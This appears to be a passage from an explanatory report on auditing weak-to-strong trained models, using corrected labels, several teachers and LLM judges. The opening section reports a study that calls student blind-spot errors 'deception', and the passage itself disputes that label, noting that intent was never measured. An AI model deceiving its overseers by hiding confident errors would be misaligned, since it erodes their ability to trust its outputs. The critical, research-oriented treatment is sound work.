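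A different danger is that the student becomes confident where its teacher is unsure. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. They used two datasets in which people had chosen the safer or less harmful of two answers. For each dataset, they trained the teacher on 5,000 human-labelled pairs, trained the student on 5,000 more labelled by the teacher, and used another 5,000 human-labelled pairs for testing. Each model learned either by imitating the preferred answers or by reinforcement learning, giving four teacher-student combinations.

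The researchers counted an error as a blind spot if the student's confidence in the right answer was below 25% and the teacher's was between 25% and 75%. Blind spots made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors, depending on the dataset and training method. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and method, errors that both models made with confidence were more common than blind spots. Blind spots were more common when the student's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But there were only eight combinations, and on one dataset the student with the most blind spots was not the one whose confidence varied most.

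The experiment is weak evidence about capable students because the published counts imply that its students chose the wrong answer for 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about as often as if they had guessed. The published figures for the most extreme setting are also inconsistent. The counts of confident errors require the student's confidence to have a standard deviation of at least 0.167, but the reported value is 0.117. Osooli and colleagues call the blind-spot errors "deception", but they measured only confidence and accuracy, not intent to deceive.

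### Collecting a small set of true outcomes

The simplest remedy is to obtain true outcomes for a small random sample of cases. In the two-feature example, an auditor that already plans to test $e_1$ needs about 130 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the student's error at a threshold of two standard errors. It needs more if it searches through many tests.

True outcomes can also help to choose among teachers. Li and Cai show that this may require far fewer outcomes than training a student from scratch, because the auditor has to estimate only how to weight the teachers. With $m$ teachers and $n$ yes-or-no outcomes, one version of their bound keeps the expected increase in squared error from choosing imperfect weights to at most

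$$\frac{m-1}{4n}.$$

For three teachers and 200 outcomes, that is 0.0025. The bound doesn't depend on how many features the student uses, but it assumes a linear student and enough unlabelled data to know exactly how the candidate students' predictions relate to one another. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data.

A random sample may miss rare cases. If one case in a thousand is of an unusual type, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. No weighting of the teachers can make up for the missing cases. An auditor who suspects a problem with a particular type of case should deliberately collect outcomes for it. The outcomes must also come from a source that doesn't share the teacher's mistakes. If the same overworked doctor provides both the training labels and the "true" diagnoses, the audit will miss the errors that appear in both.

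### Using several teachers

Averaging teachers with different errors can cancel some of those errors. If a second teacher predicts $0.5 + 0.2e_1 - 0.1e_2$, the average of the two is $0.5 + 0.2e_1$, so their mistakes about $e_2$ cancel. But both teachers give $e_1$ too little weight, and so does any average of them. Their disagreement, $0.2e_2$, contains no information about this shared mistake.

A less accurate teacher can be the better one to learn from. Suppose a third teacher predicts $0.5 + 0.3e_1 + 0.2e_2$. Its squared error is 0.04, twice that of the other two, but all of it comes from $e_2$, so a student that can use only $e_1$ learns the true rates from this teacher. Li and Cai prove that no rule based only on the sizes of the teachers' errors and the correlations between them can reliably identify the best teacher, because the best choice also depends on which errors the student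 can express.

Researchers who combine labels from several sources often estimate each source's reliability from how often the sources agree. This works if the sources make independent mistakes. Li and Cai adapt this assumption to weak-to-strong training. They assume that each teacher's prediction is a multiple of the truth plus an error unrelated to what the student learns from the other teachers. With at least three such teachers, agreement determines the teachers' relative weights but not their overall scale.

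That factor is the error in the two-feature example. Three teachers that all give $e_1$ two-thirds of its proper weight look the same as three unbiased teachers in a world where $e_1$ matters less. Outcomes can supply the factor, since only one number is left to estimate. The independence assumption can't be verified from unlabelled data, and the similarity between models' mistakes is a reason to doubt it.

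### Correcting labels with a known error process

An auditor can also correct for imperfect labels if the pattern of errors is known. Suppose an annotator sees the true outcome but randomly reports the opposite 20% of the time. In the two-feature example, the annotator's labels are positive with probability $0.5 + 0.18e_1$. The student predicts $0.5 + 0.2e_1$, so it appears to give $e_1$ slightly too much weight when audited against these labels, although it actually gives too little.

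If $s$ is the probability of a positive label when the outcome is 1, and $f$ the probability when it is 0, the auditor can replace each label $t$ with

$$\frac{t - f}{s - f}.$$

The average of the corrected labels equals the true rate. With $s$ at 0.8 and $f$ at 0.2, the corrected audit gives the right average product, 0.1. It needs almost four times as many cases as an audit with true outcomes, because the correction magnifies the noise.

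*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* extends this idea to every test in an audit and to several kinds of incomplete label. For example, a hospital may have a list of patients who certainly had a disease and records of other patients who may or may not have had it. If it knows the overall rate of the disease, $\pi$, it can calculate

$$E[c\,(y-p)] = \pi\,E[c \mid y = 1] - E[c\,p].$$

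The first average comes from the confirmed patients and the second from a random sample of all patients. In the two-feature example, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the average of $e_1$ among positive cases is 0.6, so the formula gives the correct value, 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.1. But if the hospital believes that the overall rate is 0.4, it gets 0.04 instead. It also concludes that the predictions are 0.1 too high on average, even though they are correct on average.

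A similar calculation works without individual labels. The auditor needs two groups of cases with different, known shares of positive outcomes. The positive cases must be similar across the two groups, and so must the negative cases. The paper also gives an algorithm that uses these estimates to remove witnesses. In the confirmed-patients setting, the number of cases the algorithm needs grows with the inverse fourth power of the tolerance, as it does for existing methods that use true labels.

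In experiments on four datasets, estimates from both kinds of data came close to those from correct labels. The researchers had created the incomplete labels from complete ones, so they knew how the errors arose. Estimates were less reliable with a third kind of data, in which each positive case came with a probability estimated by a separate model. That model's mistakes probably carried over into the audit. Labels from a weak teacher are most like this third kind.

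Applying the wrong correction can be worse than applying none. Suppose the teacher in the example draws each label at random using its own predicted probability. Overall, its labels are positive for 62% of the cases with outcome 1 and 38% of those with outcome 0. An auditor might measure these two rates on a small sample and then correct all the labels as if the teacher's mistakes didn't depend on $e_1$ and $e_2$. Because the mistakes do depend on them, the corrected audit gives an average product of 0.63 for $e_1$ instead of 0.1, and 0.42 for $e_2$ instead of zero, even though the two rates are exactly right.

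The same problem arises when developers use a language model to judge another model's answers. Suppose a judge normally accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 69% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is (0.69 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 70%. But if the judge shares some of this model's mistakes and so accepts 40% of its wrong answers, the true accuracy is only 58%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are fragile because a correction may fit one model better than another. It recommends using human-labelled data to estimate the judge's errors.

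*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judges that choose the better of two answers. If a judge prefers long answers, its choices alone can't show whether the longer answers were better. A few trusted labels can test the assumption needed to separate the preference for length from answer quality, but the test has to be repeated for each judge and task. Among 15 judges, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. A developer who checked only a leading model would miss the bias in the cheaper judge that makes most of the comparisons.
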